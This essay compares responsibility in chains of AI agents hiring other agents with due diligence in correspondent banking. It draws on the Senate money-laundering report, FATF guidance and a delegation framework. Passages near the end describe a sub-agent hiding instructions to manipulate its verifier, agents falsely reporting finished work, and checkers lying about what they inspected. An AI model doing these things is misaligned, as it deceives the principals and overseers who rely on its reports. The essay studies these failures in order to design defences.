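# Who is responsible when AI agents hire other AI agents, judged by the experience of correspondent banking

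## How AI agents hire other agents, and how banks serve other banks' customers

An AI agent is software that uses an AI model to carry out a task by taking actions such as buying, booking or writing to a database. An agent may do the whole task itself or pass parts of it to other agents, which may belong to other companies and can pass parts on again. The principal, the person or company for whom the work is ultimately done, may then depend on software it did not choose, from a company it has never dealt with. The law has not settled who is responsible if that software does damage.

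Correspondent banking, which is decades old, resembles AI agents hiring other agents. A small bank abroad that needs to move US dollars for its customers can open an account at an American bank and send their payments through it. The American bank then moves money for people it has never met. Regulators and banks have long argued over how much it should know about those people and what should happen when it knows too little.

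### How one agent hires another

An agent with a broad task usually begins by splitting it into parts. To restock a warehouse, it might treat finding a supplier, comparing freight prices and booking a truck as separate tasks. It then decides who does each one. Whoever hands a task to an agent, whether a person or another agent, is the delegator, and an AI agent that receives its task from another AI agent is a sub-agent. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026), a framework from Google DeepMind, lists four options. The agent can do the work itself, or give it to a sub-agent whose abilities it fully knows, one it already has grounds to trust, or one it has never worked with. These options differ in cost and in how confident the agent can be in the result.

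Often one company runs all the agents involved, and an outsider with a complaint knows where to take it. Where to complain is less clear when the agents belong to different companies. In a 2026 post on a law-journal blog, Anita Srinivasan describes systems in which a coordinating agent picks specialist agents from different companies during the task, so no human chooses the combination. Shared technical standards make this practical. For example, Google's Agent-to-Agent protocol defines how agents from different makers communicate.

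An agent can find a specialist by searching a marketplace where each listing gives a service and a price. It then gives this sub-agent up to three things: instructions, credentials and money. The instructions describe the sub-task and include any data the work needs. The credentials, such as a digital key or access token, let the sub-agent log in to a system or act in someone's name. The money can be a fee for the work, a budget to spend, or both. Each of these can go wrong separately. For example, a sub-agent with clear instructions can still hold a key that opens far more records than the job requires. For this reason, Tomašev and colleagues hold that delegation assigns authority and responsibility as well as dividing up a task, and so raises the question of who is accountable for the outcome.

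The sub-agent can then hire another agent in the same way. The sequence from the principal to the agent that finally acts is a delegation chain, and each handover is a hop. Tomašev and colleagues expect small misunderstandings to pass easily along such chains. Current agents tend to carry out any request that does not trigger a safety rule, so an instruction that is slightly wrong for its context can pass from A to B to C, with each agent serving as "an unthinking router rather than a responsible actor". They infer this from how current agents handle requests and do not measure how often it happens.

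### Marketplaces and payment services in 2026

Companies already sell the means to do all this. OKX, a cryptocurrency exchange, opened a marketplace called OKX AI in beta on June 30, 2026. According to The Block's *OKX AI unveils marketplace for agents to find work and get paid* (2026), builders list their agents there with services and prices, and agents can post work, find another agent to do it and pay when the results arrive. Payment is in stablecoins, digital tokens that their issuers peg to a currency such as the dollar. A standardized service costs a set amount per call. For complex work, a contract holds the buyer's money in escrow until delivery. Each agent keeps a single identity across all its jobs and builds a reputation under it. An OKX representative described the service as "Upwork for Agents", after the website where people hire freelancers.

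OKX's *Agents can now do real business, not just make payments*, an undated page about its payment protocol, describes an agent hiring "a specialized sub-agent" for a research task. The protocol opens an escrow, and the money moves once the work passes verification, with no person taking part. Escrow and dispute resolution were still "coming soon" when OKX wrote the page. Escrow was part of the offer by the June launch, and a Ukrainian news report, *Криптобіржа OKX хоче, щоб агенти зі штучним інтелектом платили один одному* (Сизов, 2026), named GenLayer as a partner that was adding a way for agents to settle contract disputes.

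The first services were narrow. Fifty providers took part in a closed trial, Сизов reported, and the services included a security check that an agent can run on a crypto wallet before sending money to it, and live market data priced per request. PYMNTS's *OKX Launches Marketplace for AI Agents to Do Business* (2026) lists the intended users as crypto developers and people who run a business alone. These are single hires for small jobs, and none of the accounts follows a task through a second or third hire.

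Mastercard's Agent Pay for Machines, announced on June 10, 2026, lets AI agents pay each other, sometimes in fractions of a cent, but does not find agents for anyone. According to Mastercard (2026), every agent receives a credential that others can recognize, and the organization behind the agent sets spending limits that software enforces. Mastercard guarantees settlement, whether the money comes from a card, an account or stablecoins. In one of the company's examples, a logistics agent pays for freight, reserves a loading bay, buys temperature-monitoring data and settles warehouse fees while a shipment is in transit. Weiss (2026), in *Mastercard launches protocol to let AI agents pay each other, send micropayments*, adds that the system uses blockchains, which are shared ledgers, to record the permissions people give their agents, so that other parties can check whether an agent is acting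 as instructed.

Services that let agents hire other agents are available, but it is unclear how much agents use them. In June, Weiss put agent payments at a fraction of wider commerce, and Mastercard's product chief, Jorn Lambert, was less certain about payments between machines than about chatbots that help people shop. *AI agents are shopping like never before* (Roberts, 2026) reports that by October Lambert was speaking of "a bit of a turning point". It also describes a Mastercard demonstration in which a granola bar maker gives an agent $400 to build and run an advertising campaign, including the cost of images, music and a script. However, Lambert has a product to sell, and the growth he pointed to came from consumers sending personal agents to shop.

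### A firm, three agents and a bad booking

An invented case shows where responsibility becomes hard to assign. A furniture maker has sixty orders to deliver to customers in another region. It gives its purchasing agent, A, a freight budget of $10,000 and access to the order file, which holds each customer's name, address and telephone number. A has no freight contacts, so it hires B, a freight-sourcing agent from a second company, and passes on both the budget and the file. B plans a route, then hires C, a booking agent from a third company, and passes on the budget and the file again.

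C books a carrier for $9,400 when others were offering the same service for about $6,000, so the firm overpays by about $3,400. While collecting quotes, C also sends the complete order file to twelve carriers, only one of which will handle the goods, and so exposes the personal details of sixty customers.

The safeguards on sale in 2026 would probably not have stopped this. A spending limit of $10,000 permits a payment of $9,400. Escrow releases the money when the work is delivered, and the booking is real. A public record of A's permissions would show that A was allowed to buy freight. None of these checks whether the price was good or whether the carriers needed the telephone numbers. The firm might get some money back, but it cannot recall the file. Tomašev and colleagues give sending an external email as an example of an irreversible act that needs stricter control than drafting one.

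The firm also can't see much of what happened. It has its own instruction to A and whatever A reports back. A has records of its deal with B, but only B has records of its dealings with both A and C. C may have no way to ask the firm anything. Srinivasan writes that a deployer, the company that puts an agent to use, may not even know which agents further down the chain worked on its behalf, and that exchanges between agents typically aren't logged. The furniture maker might first hear of C when a customer complains about calls from an unfamiliar trucking company.

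### A dollar payment through two banks, then three

An importer in a small country owes $20,000 to a parts supplier in Ohio. The importer's bank has no branch in the United States, but it holds a dollar account at a US bank. The US bank is the correspondent, meaning that it holds an account for another bank and makes payments through it. The importer's bank is the respondent, the correspondent's direct customer. Foreign banks usually open such accounts to gain access to the US financial system or to services they cannot get at home, and international trade depends on the connection. This explanation comes from *Due Diligence Programs for Correspondent Accounts for Foreign Financial Institutions*, a section of the manual for US bank examiners from the FFIEC, the council of US banking regulators.

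The payment takes three steps:

1. The importer instructs the respondent to pay, and the respondent deducts the equivalent of $20,000 in local currency from the importer's account.
2. The respondent sends the correspondent a payment message.
3. The correspondent deducts $20,000 from the respondent's dollar account and credits the supplier, or passes the money on to the supplier's own bank.

The respondent knows the importer well, or should, because it opened the importer's account, has the payment history and can ask to see the invoice. The correspondent knows the respondent, but all it normally has on the importer is what is in the payment message, chiefly a name, an account number and an amount. It also does not study each payment closely. The FFIEC tells examiners that a correspondent's periodic review need not ordinarily cover every transaction, as long as the bank can judge whether the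 type and volume of activity fit what it knows about the purpose of the account.

Now suppose the importer banks with a provincial savings bank that is too small to have a US account. The savings bank instead sends the $20,000 through its account at the respondent, which makes it a nested bank. In a nested relationship, banks that the correspondent does not serve directly use the respondent's account at the correspondent. FFIEC treats this as a legitimate way for smaller institutions to reach the international system, but also as a source of risk, because the correspondent may not know the nested banks, which are not its customers.

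| Party | Deals directly with | Normally knows | Normally does not know |
|---|---|---|---|
| Importer | Savings bank | Its own order and the supplier | Which banks carry the payment |
| Savings bank (nested) | Importer and respondent | The importer's identity and account history | What checks the correspondent makes |
| Respondent | Savings bank and correspondent | The savings bank's business, and the payment message | The importer's account history |
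| Correspondent | Respondent, and the supplier or its bank | The respondent's business, and the payment message | The importer's records, and possibly that the savings bank is involved |

Whether the savings bank appears in the payment depends partly on the payment's format. If it doesn't appear, the correspondent has to look for patterns in the payments. FFIEC mentions two signs of nesting: payments to or from countries where the respondent has no known business, and totals well above what the respondent would be expected to send. The correspondent can also ask the respondent, although US rules impose no general duty to investigate a respondent's customers.

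### Causing a harm, answering for it and paying for it

People often use the word "responsible" for three things. One is causation. C caused the furniture maker's losses in the everyday sense, since C made the booking and sent out the file. But A and B contributed by handing over sixty telephone numbers that nobody needed to quote a price. An investigator would need a record of what passed at each hop to sort out the contributions. Srinivasan argues that without such a record, an injured party faces a nearly impossible task in court.

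Accountability is the duty to explain what happened and to face consequences for it. It falls on people and companies, because an apology from a booking program does nothing for an injured customer. C's company can be asked to explain the price, and B's company can be asked why it chose C. The furniture maker is accountable to its sixty customers, who gave it their addresses and have never heard of the other two companies.

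Liability is the legal duty to pay for or repair a harm. A contract or a statute can place it on someone who did not cause the harm, and a company that must give a full explanation may owe no money. For instance, the terms of service of B's company might limit compensation to the price of the job.

The same distinctions apply to the banks. The importer's $20,000 could turn out to come from a fraud that the correspondent did not cause. The correspondent must still answer to its supervisors for whether its controls were reasonably designed to detect such payments. Whether it owes the victims anything is a further legal question.

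### Why the two structures are comparable

Access passes from party to party in both cases, although the payment order travels toward the correspondent and the task travels away from the furniture maker. The correspondent lets the respondent use its dollar services, and the respondent extends that use to the savings bank. The furniture maker authorizes A to spend its money and use its data, and A passes this authority to B, which passes it to C. In both cases the party that first grants access has a direct relationship only with the next party, so the correspondent has no contract with the savings bank, and the furniture maker has none with C's company. Each depends on a middle party to choose well and to report honestly on the parties beyond it.

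A duty that works for banks may fail for AI agents. A bank is supposed to pass on a payment order unchanged, whereas each agent in a chain interprets its task and may change it before passing it on. Banks also hold licenses and deal with each other through lasting accounts, while an agent can hire another it has never dealt with for a single call.

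## What a bank must know about its customer's customers

In the 1990s a foreign bank that wanted a dollar account in the United States often needed little more than a valid license from its own country. US banks took the license as proof of good standing and rarely asked whether other banks would use the account. In 2001 a Senate investigation exposed the risks of this practice, and Congress changed the law the same year. Banks and regulators have since argued about whether the duty to check stops at the respondent (the foreign bank that holds the account), includes other banks that use its account, or extends to every person whose money passes through.

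### A bank inside another bank's account

Democratic staff of the US Senate's Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations, working for Senator Carl Levin, spent a year investigating correspondent banking. They surveyed 20 banks, subpoenaed records from 19 and assembled ten case histories of money laundering, which means moving criminal money through accounts or businesses to hide its source. Their report, *Correspondent Banking* (February 2001), concluded that weak checks had made US correspondent accounts a gateway for criminals.

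One case concerned American International Bank (AIB) in Antigua. AIB was an offshore bank, meaning its license barred it from serving Antigua's residents. It held accounts at Bank of America, Chase Manhattan and several other US banks, and it let other offshore banks use them. One of these was Caribbean American Bank (CAB), which had no office of its own and served a single fraud. The organizers posed as agents for wealthy investors and charged businesses an advance fee for arranging a loan, then set conditions the applicants could not meet and kept the fee. According to the fuller account in the U.S. Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations' *Role of U.S. Correspondent Banking in International Money Laundering* (2001), they took up to $60 million from 300 to 400 firms and individuals in ten countries.

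The money moved in three steps:

1. A victim wired the fee to AIB's account at a US bank.
2. AIB credited CAB on its own books, and CAB credited companies that the organizers controlled.
3. The organizers sent the money out again through AIB's US accounts, some of it to accounts they held at other US banks and securities firms.

The US banks dealt only with AIB. Some did not know that AIB had client banks, and others left it to AIB to check them. AIB was badly placed to do that, because its owner, William Cooper, had set up CAB and the two companies that owned it. CAB's license application stated that no owner had a criminal record, although one had been convicted of murder. The $1 million in capital that Antigua required came from a victim's payment, and the organizers shared it out once an auditor had confirmed the money was there. Cooper told the Senate staff that he had not known of the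 fraud. US prosecutors indicted him for money laundering in 1999.

Bank of America's manager for the account knew Cooper personally, visited AIB twice and admired it as "a very slick operation", but also looked after 80 banks. Because Bank of America lent AIB nothing, it watched the account less closely, and nobody recorded what activity to expect in it. In under three years, $128 million passed through the account. In October 1995, after several large checks turned out to be forgeries, a colleague wrote in a memo that AIB seemed to be "dealing with clients on their side that are unknown to them". The colleague proposed a background check, and also a longer hold on AIB's deposits to protect Bank of America from an overdraft.

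A simple inquiry about CAB would have raised doubts. In early 1997 an Antiguan law firm looked into it for a Russian bank that was considering a deal. The lawyers found that CAB's owners were companies that did not have to name their shareholders, and that its annual returns reported no movement of money. They also found that Barclays in Antigua had made inquiries about CAB and advised its customers against a transaction. The lawyers did not need to look at CAB's depositors to learn any of this, and a US bank could have commissioned the same inquiry if it had known that CAB was using the account.

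Most of the banks never asked respondents about their client banks, and Harris Bank International in New York had a policy of not asking. None of the US banks that the staff contacted required respondents to name the banks that would use their accounts. In 1999, First Union rejected an application from a bank in Dominica, unaware that it had been handling that bank's transfers for two years through another respondent's account. But even banks that knew about such use did not always object to it. A Chase banker knew that other banks used AIB's account and did not object, because those banks would otherwise have had no way into the US financial system.

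The banks asked more questions when their own money was at stake. One correspondent had held AIB's account for a year before it asked for a breakdown of AIB's deposits, details of its managers' experience and a description of bank regulation in Antigua. It asked only when AIB requested an unsecured line of credit, though it could have asked a year earlier. The correspondent would have lost money on a bad loan, but a fraud passing through the account cost it nothing.

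### From the Senate report to section 312

On the day the staff published their report, Levin promised a bill to ban accounts for shell banks, which have no physical presence in any country, and to require more care with offshore banks, according to International Information Programs (2001), a US government information service. A month later, in *Statement of Senator Carl Levin*, Levin (2001) argued that criminals could use a foreign bank's account to do indirectly what they could not readily do directly. Susan Collins, the Republican who chaired the hearings, agreed that banks had to screen and monitor respondents better, but warned that a duty to investigate every customer of every respondent could be impractical and do the industry more harm than good. The later rules reflect both Levin's call for stricter controls and Collins's concern about the burden on banks.

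Congress passed the USA PATRIOT Act in October 2001, weeks after the September 11 attacks, but its provisions on correspondent accounts closely match the earlier Senate findings. The Senate staff had identified three kinds of high-risk bank: shell banks, offshore banks, and banks licensed by countries that did not cooperate against money laundering. Section 313 of the Act bars US banks from holding accounts for shell banks. Section 312 requires US banks to apply stricter checks to the other two kinds and to find out whether such a bank has client banks of its own.

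The Treasury's Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN) then had to write detailed rules for section 312. Many commenters on its first draft, in 2002, complained that "correspondent account" covered almost any dealing with a foreign institution, including accounts that a foreign bank used only for its own money. Three members of Congress wanted to keep the broad definition. FinCEN's *Special Due Diligence Programs for Certain Foreign Accounts* (2006) kept it and gave banks more freedom to match their checks to the risk. FinCEN reasoned that a US bank cannot always tell whether a foreign bank's "own" account is carrying customers' money, and it cited a case from the Senate report in which a Cayman Islands bank had mixed its own money with its customers'.

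FinCEN sought comment on the stricter checks a second time, and they are now part of the same regulation, 31 CFR 1010.610. In April 2026, the Code of Federal Regulations' *Special Standards of Diligence; Prohibitions; and Special Measures* still listed the section that applies these duties to banks.

### What the US regulation requires

The regulation covers regular relationships. If a US bank makes a single trade with a foreign bank and has no arrangement to provide continuing services, there is no correspondent account and these duties do not apply. Once there is an account, the US bank needs a due diligence program for it. As FFIEC sets out the steps, the bank first decides whether the account calls for enhanced due diligence, the stricter set of checks. It then assesses the risk of money laundering, using five factors where they are relevant:

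- the foreign bank's business and the markets it serves;
- the type and purpose of the account, and the activity the US bank expects in it;
- the nature and length of its relationship with the foreign bank and that bank's affiliates;
- the anti-money-laundering rules and supervision in the country that issued the license and, where information is reasonably available, in the home country of any company that owns the foreign bank;
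- what the US bank knows, or can reasonably find out, about the foreign bank's record on money laundering.

Finally, the bank sets controls to match the risk and periodically compares the account's activity with what it expected. Bank of America would have struggled with at least two of these factors in AIB's case. It had no expected level of activity to compare with the $128 million, and its manager relied on Cooper's reputation despite having heard that Antigua's supervision was weak.

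A US bank must apply enhanced due diligence to a foreign bank that has an offshore license. It must do the same if the Treasury has designated the country that licensed the foreign bank as warranting special measures, or if an international body to which the United States belongs has designated that country as non-cooperative and the United States agrees. The US bank must take reasonable steps to scrutinize the account more closely, which can include studying the foreign bank's anti-money-laundering program. It must also take reasonable steps to find out whether the foreign bank lets other foreign banks use the account and, if the foreign bank's shares are not publicly traded, to identify everyone who owns 10 percent or more of it.

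If there are nested banks, the US bank must gather enough information to assess and reduce the risk they bring. This includes their identity "as appropriate", so the bank does not always need a full list of names. AIB's offshore license would now oblige Bank of America to ask about banks such as CAB. The importer's savings bank reaches the dollar system through a larger bank at home. If that larger bank has an ordinary license from a country that nobody has designated, the regulation does not require its correspondent to ask who is nested in the account. The correspondent may still apply any of the enhanced measures to an account it considers high-risk.

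A bank must have procedures for cases where it cannot complete its checks, for instance because the respondent won't identify its owners. These must set out when to refuse to open the account, suspend transactions, file a suspicious activity report with the authorities, or close the account. Deciding this in advance matters because banks found it hard to act once a relationship had begun. First Union asked the Dominican bank to close a money market account. The Dominican bank refused, and First Union waited another nine months before closing the account itself, while millions of dollars more moved through it. Bank of America attributed a similar delay to fear of a lawsuit, although the staff of the U.S. Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations found no case in which a foreign bank had sued.

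### Checking the controls instead of the customers

The international standard comes from the Financial Action Task Force (FATF), an intergovernmental body that issues recommendations against money laundering and terrorist financing. Its Recommendation 10 covers checks on customers in general, and Recommendation 13 adds duties for cross-border correspondent accounts. FATF's *Guidance on Correspondent Banking Services* (October 2016) explains how the two relate. The guidance is not binding, and national authorities set the rules that banks must obey.

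FATF wrote that there is "no expectation, intention or requirement" for a correspondent to carry out due diligence on its respondent's customers. The correspondent must instead verify who owns and controls the respondent, learn what kinds of customers will use the account, and find out whether the authorities have investigated the respondent. A senior manager must approve the relationship.

The correspondent must also assess the respondent's controls against money laundering. At a minimum, FATF expects it to review the respondent's systems and confirm that an independent auditor tests them. For a riskier respondent, it may need to read the audit, interview the compliance staff or visit. FATF suggests one possible starting point, the Wolfsberg questionnaire, which is a standard set of questions that an association of large global banks drew up about a bank's anti-money-laundering work.

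A respondent's answers about itself in a questionnaire may be wrong. Executives of Banco Republica, an Argentine bank, told their Citibank relationship manager at annual reviews that their bank had an anti-money-laundering program. The manager did not ask for documents to confirm this. Argentina's central bank had reported in 1996 and 1998 that Banco Republica had no such program.

Written policies can mislead in the same way. Overseas Development Bank and Trust, another bank that used AIB's accounts, sent a US correspondent a policy in 1996 that required full details of each account's owner and a copy of the owner's passport. When the bank changed hands in 1999, it could not establish who owned nearly 45 percent of its roughly 3,000 accounts. The policy was sound, so a correspondent that read only the policy would have found nothing wrong. Asking for a few dozen randomly chosen customer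 files would probably have exposed the problem. To test a respondent's controls, a correspondent may therefore have to look at a small sample of the respondent's customers.

FATF goes further than the US regulation on nested banks, because it does not limit the duty to certain kinds of license. The respondent should tell the correspondent that it has nested relationships and where the nested banks do business, and it should include every party in its payment messages. The correspondent should understand how the respondent controls the risks from these banks. It should also look for nested banks that the respondent has not disclosed, and follow up when it finds one. The importer's correspondent should therefore know about the savings bank, but it still does not vet the importer.

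The correspondent learns about individual customers mainly by asking about particular payments. When its monitoring system flags an unusual one, it sends the respondent a request for information. Suppose the importer, who usually pays $20,000 for parts, sends $400,000 to an unknown company. The correspondent might ask how long the importer has been a customer, where the money came from and what the payment was for. FATF says that correspondents in practice send such requests after the payment has gone through, so the answer comes too late to stop that payment, though it may help the authorities or prevent a repeat. For higher-risk accounts, a bank can monitor payments as they happen.

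### Direct access and borrowed checks

The rule is stricter for payable-through accounts, which let the respondent's customers use the correspondent account directly, for example by writing checks on it. In an ordinary payment, the importer instructs the respondent, which can question or refuse the order before it reaches the correspondent. A check written on a payable-through account goes straight to the correspondent, so the respondent cannot stop it first.

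FATF therefore expects the correspondent to be able to identify the account's ultimate user. The correspondent must also satisfy itself that the respondent has checked everyone with direct access, monitors what they do and can hand over records on each of them on request. Under the US regulation, the enhanced due diligence that some foreign banks trigger includes finding out who can direct payments through the account, where the money comes from and who ultimately owns it. Even before these rules, only six of the banks in the 2000 Senate survey offered such access.

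A correspondent can also save work by using another bank's checks on the same respondent, if national law permits this and the correspondent meets the conditions in FATF's Recommendation 17, on relying on third parties. It must be able to get copies of the information without delay and be satisfied that the other bank is regulated and has reliable procedures. Even then, "ultimate responsibility" stays with the correspondent. If the other bank's file lists the wrong owner, the correspondent answers to its own supervisor for the mistake.

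Each bank is responsible for the checks on its own direct customer, whoever carries them out. A correspondent that relies on someone else's file is therefore still responsible for checking the respondent, but it does not take on the respondent's separate duty to check its own customer, the importer.

### Why banks thought they had to check everyone

Many banks nevertheless came to believe they had a duty to "know your customer's customer", or KYCC. FATF said in a public statement in June 2015 that its standards contained no such duty. Banks welcomed this but asked what their supervisors would expect of them, since supervisors decide whether a bank has done enough. FATF answered in the 2016 guidance, where it said the term KYCC had caused "a lot of confusion". It listed that confusion, along with low profits, the cost of compliance and the size of penalties, among the reasons banks were ending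 relationships with whole countries or classes of customer.

The term "customer's customer" can cause confusion because it covers both a nested bank and a person with a savings account. A bank that hears it must ask about nested banks can easily conclude that it must ask about individual savers too. The rules also require banks to learn about particular people, such as those who can direct payments through a payable-through account. According to FFIEC, a US bank has no general duty to check a respondent's customers, but it may need more information about particular transactions to meet its duties on sanctions and suspicious activity.

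Banks also have reasons to do more than the rules require. US law requires controls "reasonably designed" to detect money laundering but does not specify how many payments a bank must query. An examiner judges those controls later, perhaps after a scandal, when the payment that mattered is easy to pick out. A bank may face a penalty if it asked too little, but has only wasted some money if it asked too much. Telling a cautious bank that KYCC is not required may therefore do little to change its behavior.

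### Whether the line holds

There are good practical reasons to make banks check a respondent's controls but leave the respondent to vet its own customers. Three-quarters of the banks in the Senate survey had more than 1,000 correspondent relationships. If each respondent had 10,000 customers, a bank required to vet them all would have to check more than ten million people with whom it had no contract. The respondents' other correspondents would have to vet many of the same people again. One US bank had 31 managers for 2,975 relationships, or 96 each, which left little time to examine even the respondents. The respondent already has the customer's file and can telephone the customer.

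The first argument against drawing a line between a bank's customers and its customers' customers is that a correspondent may request much the same information about both. FATF's sample questions about a respondent's customer cover the purpose of the account, the source of the money, the owners of the customer's parent company and whether the respondent rates the customer as high-risk. A correspondent that queries many payments will build up files on a large number of people. If it learns something suspicious about one of them, it may have to report it, so it cannot treat the answers as the respondent's business alone.

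How much a bank asks about its customers' customers also depends on the threshold at which its monitoring flags a transaction. In the Senate survey, seven of the 17 banks that could answer reported no possible money laundering by correspondent clients from 1995 to 1999, while one had filed 564 reports about strings of travelers checks and money orders. Monitoring has improved since then, but FATF did not set a numerical threshold. A bank that lowers its threshold far enough will in effect be checking its customers' customers.

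Still, a request for information demands less of the correspondent than full due diligence. It starts with a particular payment, and the correspondent does not have to identify the customer from scratch or keep the file up to date for years. It also tests the respondent, because a bank that knows its customers can quickly explain the $400,000 payment and produce the invoice, while one that ignores its own written policy will struggle. FATF treats a late or incomplete answer as a possible sign that the respondent cannot manage its risks, and says that it may lead the correspondent to file a suspicious transaction report. Asking about individual payments is therefore part of checking the respondent's controls. The line still divides the work between the banks, but it does not limit what a correspondent may need to know.

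Asking the respondent about its customers fails when the respondent is dishonest. In October 1994 Bank of America discovered that a sports-betting company was using AIB's account. Cooper replied that dealing with such companies was "clearly not our policy" and that AIB was ending the relationship. But AIB kept other betting clients for years. Under today's rules Bank of America would also have to ask about nested banks, but the answers would come from Cooper, who had set up CAB. More questions to AIB might only have produced more false assurances. Bank of America would have needed evidence from elsewhere, such as the forged checks or the records that the Antiguan lawyers found, and it would have had to be willing to close a profitable account because of that evidence.

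## Google DeepMind's proposal for answering for sub-agents

A correspondent bank assesses its respondent's controls and leaves the respondent to vet its own customers. In February 2026, Tomašev and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed a similar division of work for AI agents. If A hires B and B hires C, B checks C, and A checks how well B does so. B also answers to A for whatever C does. The proposal is an untested framework, and its sample changes to existing agent protocols are only illustrations. Other researchers have tried to calculate each agent's share of responsibility, and they disagree about whether an agent that hands over a whole task still bears any responsibility.

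### B's signed report on C

A often cannot watch C directly. It has no contract with C, and B may want to hide its supplier from its client. Tomašev and colleagues therefore have B do the watching:

1. B monitors C's work and writes a short report. In the authors' example, the report records that a sub-task is complete, gives it a quality score of 0.87 and lists the computing time used.
2. B signs the report cryptographically, so that it cannot later deny having written it, and sends it to A with its own progress update.
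3. When B delivers the finished job, it includes the signed statements about the work below it. A checks B's own work, then uses the statements to check that B verified C's.

A also needs a reason to believe B's reports, so a trusted third party certifies B's monitoring process. The certificate shows that B can check a sub-agent, but not that it checked C on this job. It may also go out of date when B's company changes the underlying model.

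A report can also be accurate but omit the harm. In the furniture maker's case, B could truthfully report that C had booked a carrier for $9,400, within the budget. The report would leave out the overpayment of about $3,400 and the sixty exposed telephone numbers, because nobody had asked about them.

Google DeepMind's proposal includes a partial remedy called contract-first decomposition. Before an agent delegates a task, it must decide how it will verify the result. If it cannot verify the result, it must split the task into smaller ones whose results it can verify. A could have required three competing quotes with the booking, which would probably have exposed the price. The file is harder to protect this way. A booking confirmation cannot show that C didn't send the file to anyone else, so B would need a record of C's messages, which C's company might refuse to share.

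Existing protocols supported little of this when the paper was written. Google's Agent-to-Agent protocol had no standard place for a chain of signatures, and a delegator accepted a task as complete once the sub-agent marked it complete.

### How errors add up along a chain

Long chains need very accurate reports. Tomašev and colleagues give no error rate, but suppose each report is accurate 95% of the time and an error in one doesn't change the chance of an error in another. The chance that five reports in a row are all accurate is then about 77% (0.95⁵), and for ten reports it is about 60%. To get five accurate reports in a row 95% of the time, each would have to be accurate about 99% of the time.

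Errors may well be correlated, for instance because several agents run on the same AI model and misread the same document in the same way. If each report is still accurate 95% of the time, the chance that all five are accurate can be anywhere from 75%, when no two errors ever occur in the same chain, to 95%, when errors always occur together. Correlation of this kind therefore makes a fully accurate chain more likely. It also makes the remaining failures harder to notice, as a count of 1,000 chains shows:

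| | Independent errors | Errors that always coincide |
|---|---|---|
| Chains with at least one wrong report | about 226 | 50 |
| Chains with exactly one wrong report | about 204 | 0 |
| Chains with all five reports wrong | almost none | 50 |

If one of the five reports is wrong, an accurate one may contradict it, but if all five are wrong in the same way, A finds no contradiction to investigate.

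Correlation also reduces the value of a second opinion. If A pays another agent to check C as well, and each checker is wrong 5% of the time, both will be wrong on one job in 400 if their errors are independent. If their errors always coincide, the second checker adds nothing, because both will be wrong on one job in 20.

Tomašev and colleagues warn that reliance on a few underlying models could make many agents fail together. They also describe an attack in which a sub-agent hides instructions in its work to manipulate the AI that verifies it. If B passes that work up the chain, the same instructions might fool A's verifier too. A would be safer if its checks used a different model from B's, or did not use a language model at all. For example, a simple program can compare a price with three quotes.

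### What B's report is based on

B's signature proves that B made a statement, but B may know only what C told it. *RAILS* (de Valois-Franklin and Bogdan, 2026) examines how reliable such a statement is. In it, de Valois-Franklin and Bogdan, who work for Evolutionairy AI, propose a protocol of the same name for deciding, before payment becomes final, whether an agent has done what it was hired to do. To test part of the protocol, they wrote 180 artificial cases in which an agent reports that it has finished a job, and asked nine language models available in June 2026 whether to accept the work.

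Some cases came in matched pairs with the same task and wording, but one report was true and the other false. When the models had only the agent's own report, none of them accepted the true one more often than the false one. They could not have told the two apart, because the researchers had built the pairs so that nothing in the text revealed the defect. The outcome then depended heavily on each model's general willingness to trust, and the share of defective work that a model accepted on the agent's word ranged from zero to 96.7%. The four models that accepted none of it also accepted no more than half of the legitimate work. But when the evidence included a reliable log that listed the failing tests, all nine models rejected the defective work.

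RAILS therefore ranks evidence by its source. An agent's unsupported statement ranks lowest. A signed statement ranks only slightly higher, because the signature stops the agent from denying that it made the statement but doesn't make the statement true. Statements from outside witnesses and receipts from systems with no stake in the result rank above these, records from protected hardware rank higher still, and mathematical proof ranks highest. The parties agree in advance on the weakest evidence that can release a payment, and the protocol ignores any verdict that relied on something weaker.

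Evidence that passes through several agents ranks no higher than the weakest form it takes along the way. If C has a receipt from the carrier and B only summarizes it, A has B's word rather than the receipt, so B should forward the original.

The ranking still depends on checkers being honest about what they looked at. A checker could claim to have read the receipt when it had read only C's summary, and de Valois-Franklin and Bogdan concede that one such lie may go unnoticed. In their simulations, auditors needed a median of about 547 rounds to catch a dishonest checker when they sampled 2% of cases, and about 46 rounds when they sampled 40%. Such audits could work for an agent that checks thousands of jobs under one identity, but they would not protect the customer of an agent hired once.

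### Who pays, and where an agent must stop

Tomašev and colleagues hold that an agent answers for the whole task it accepted and cannot excuse itself by blaming a subcontractor. Claims follow the contracts, so the furniture maker would claim its losses from B's company, which would then claim from C's company. If C's company had disappeared, B's company would bear the loss.

The furniture maker could still recover little, especially if B's terms limit compensation. Under the proposal, agents would post a bond that they lose if a dispute goes against them, but in the sample bid the bond is 50 cents on a job priced at about $5. A customer must also object within a set period. An error that comes to light later lowers the agent's reputation score but doesn't necessarily get the customer any money back. That would matter for the order file, because months might pass before anyone traced the unwanted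 calls to C.

A liability firebreak is a point in the chain where an agent must either accept full liability for everything that happens below that point, which in effect insures the user, or stop and ask the human principal for new authority. Suppose the furniture maker places a firebreak before any hire that B makes. If B's company accepts liability, the furniture maker can claim the whole loss from that company, whatever C's contract says. Otherwise, B has to tell the furniture maker that it wants to hire C, and someone there might ask why C needs the telephone numbers.

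B is software and has no money of its own, so its acceptance must bind the company behind it, and that company needs enough funds or insurance to pay what B promised. A payment limit would stop B and C from spending more than $10,000, but it would not cap the cost of a leaked file.

Deciding where to put the firebreaks is also difficult. The proposal calls for stricter firebreaks before actions that can't be undone. By that test, the furniture maker needs one before C sends out the file, which can't be taken back, even if the freight booking could be cancelled. But if every hire triggers a request for approval, people may start approving without reading, a danger the proposal acknowledges. It also warns against what the researcher Madeleine Elish called a moral crumple zone, where a person with no real control over a system takes the blame when it fails. An employee who sees only C's name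 and a price, and has a minute to click "approve", would be in that position.

A firebreak settles who pays for C's mistake, but C may still make it. The paper's concern about agents as unthinking routers of instructions applies here. It uses the term "zone of indifference", from the study of organizations, for the range of orders that a subordinate carries out without thinking about them. For current AI agents, that range is limited mainly by safety rules. Asking twelve carriers for a quote is harmless, and so is attaching an order file when the recipient needs it. To avoid the mistake, C would have had to notice that these carriers did not need the file yet.

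Google DeepMind proposes making agents question their instructions more often. An agent would recognize when a permitted request is unclear or out of place, then challenge the delegator or ask for a human check. It would do this more on risky or uncertain tasks than on routine ones, but the proposal includes no test for telling the two apart. Google DeepMind also notes that agents may be unlikely to challenge a request, because models tend to follow instructions and agree with whoever gives them.

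### Dividing responsibility by formula

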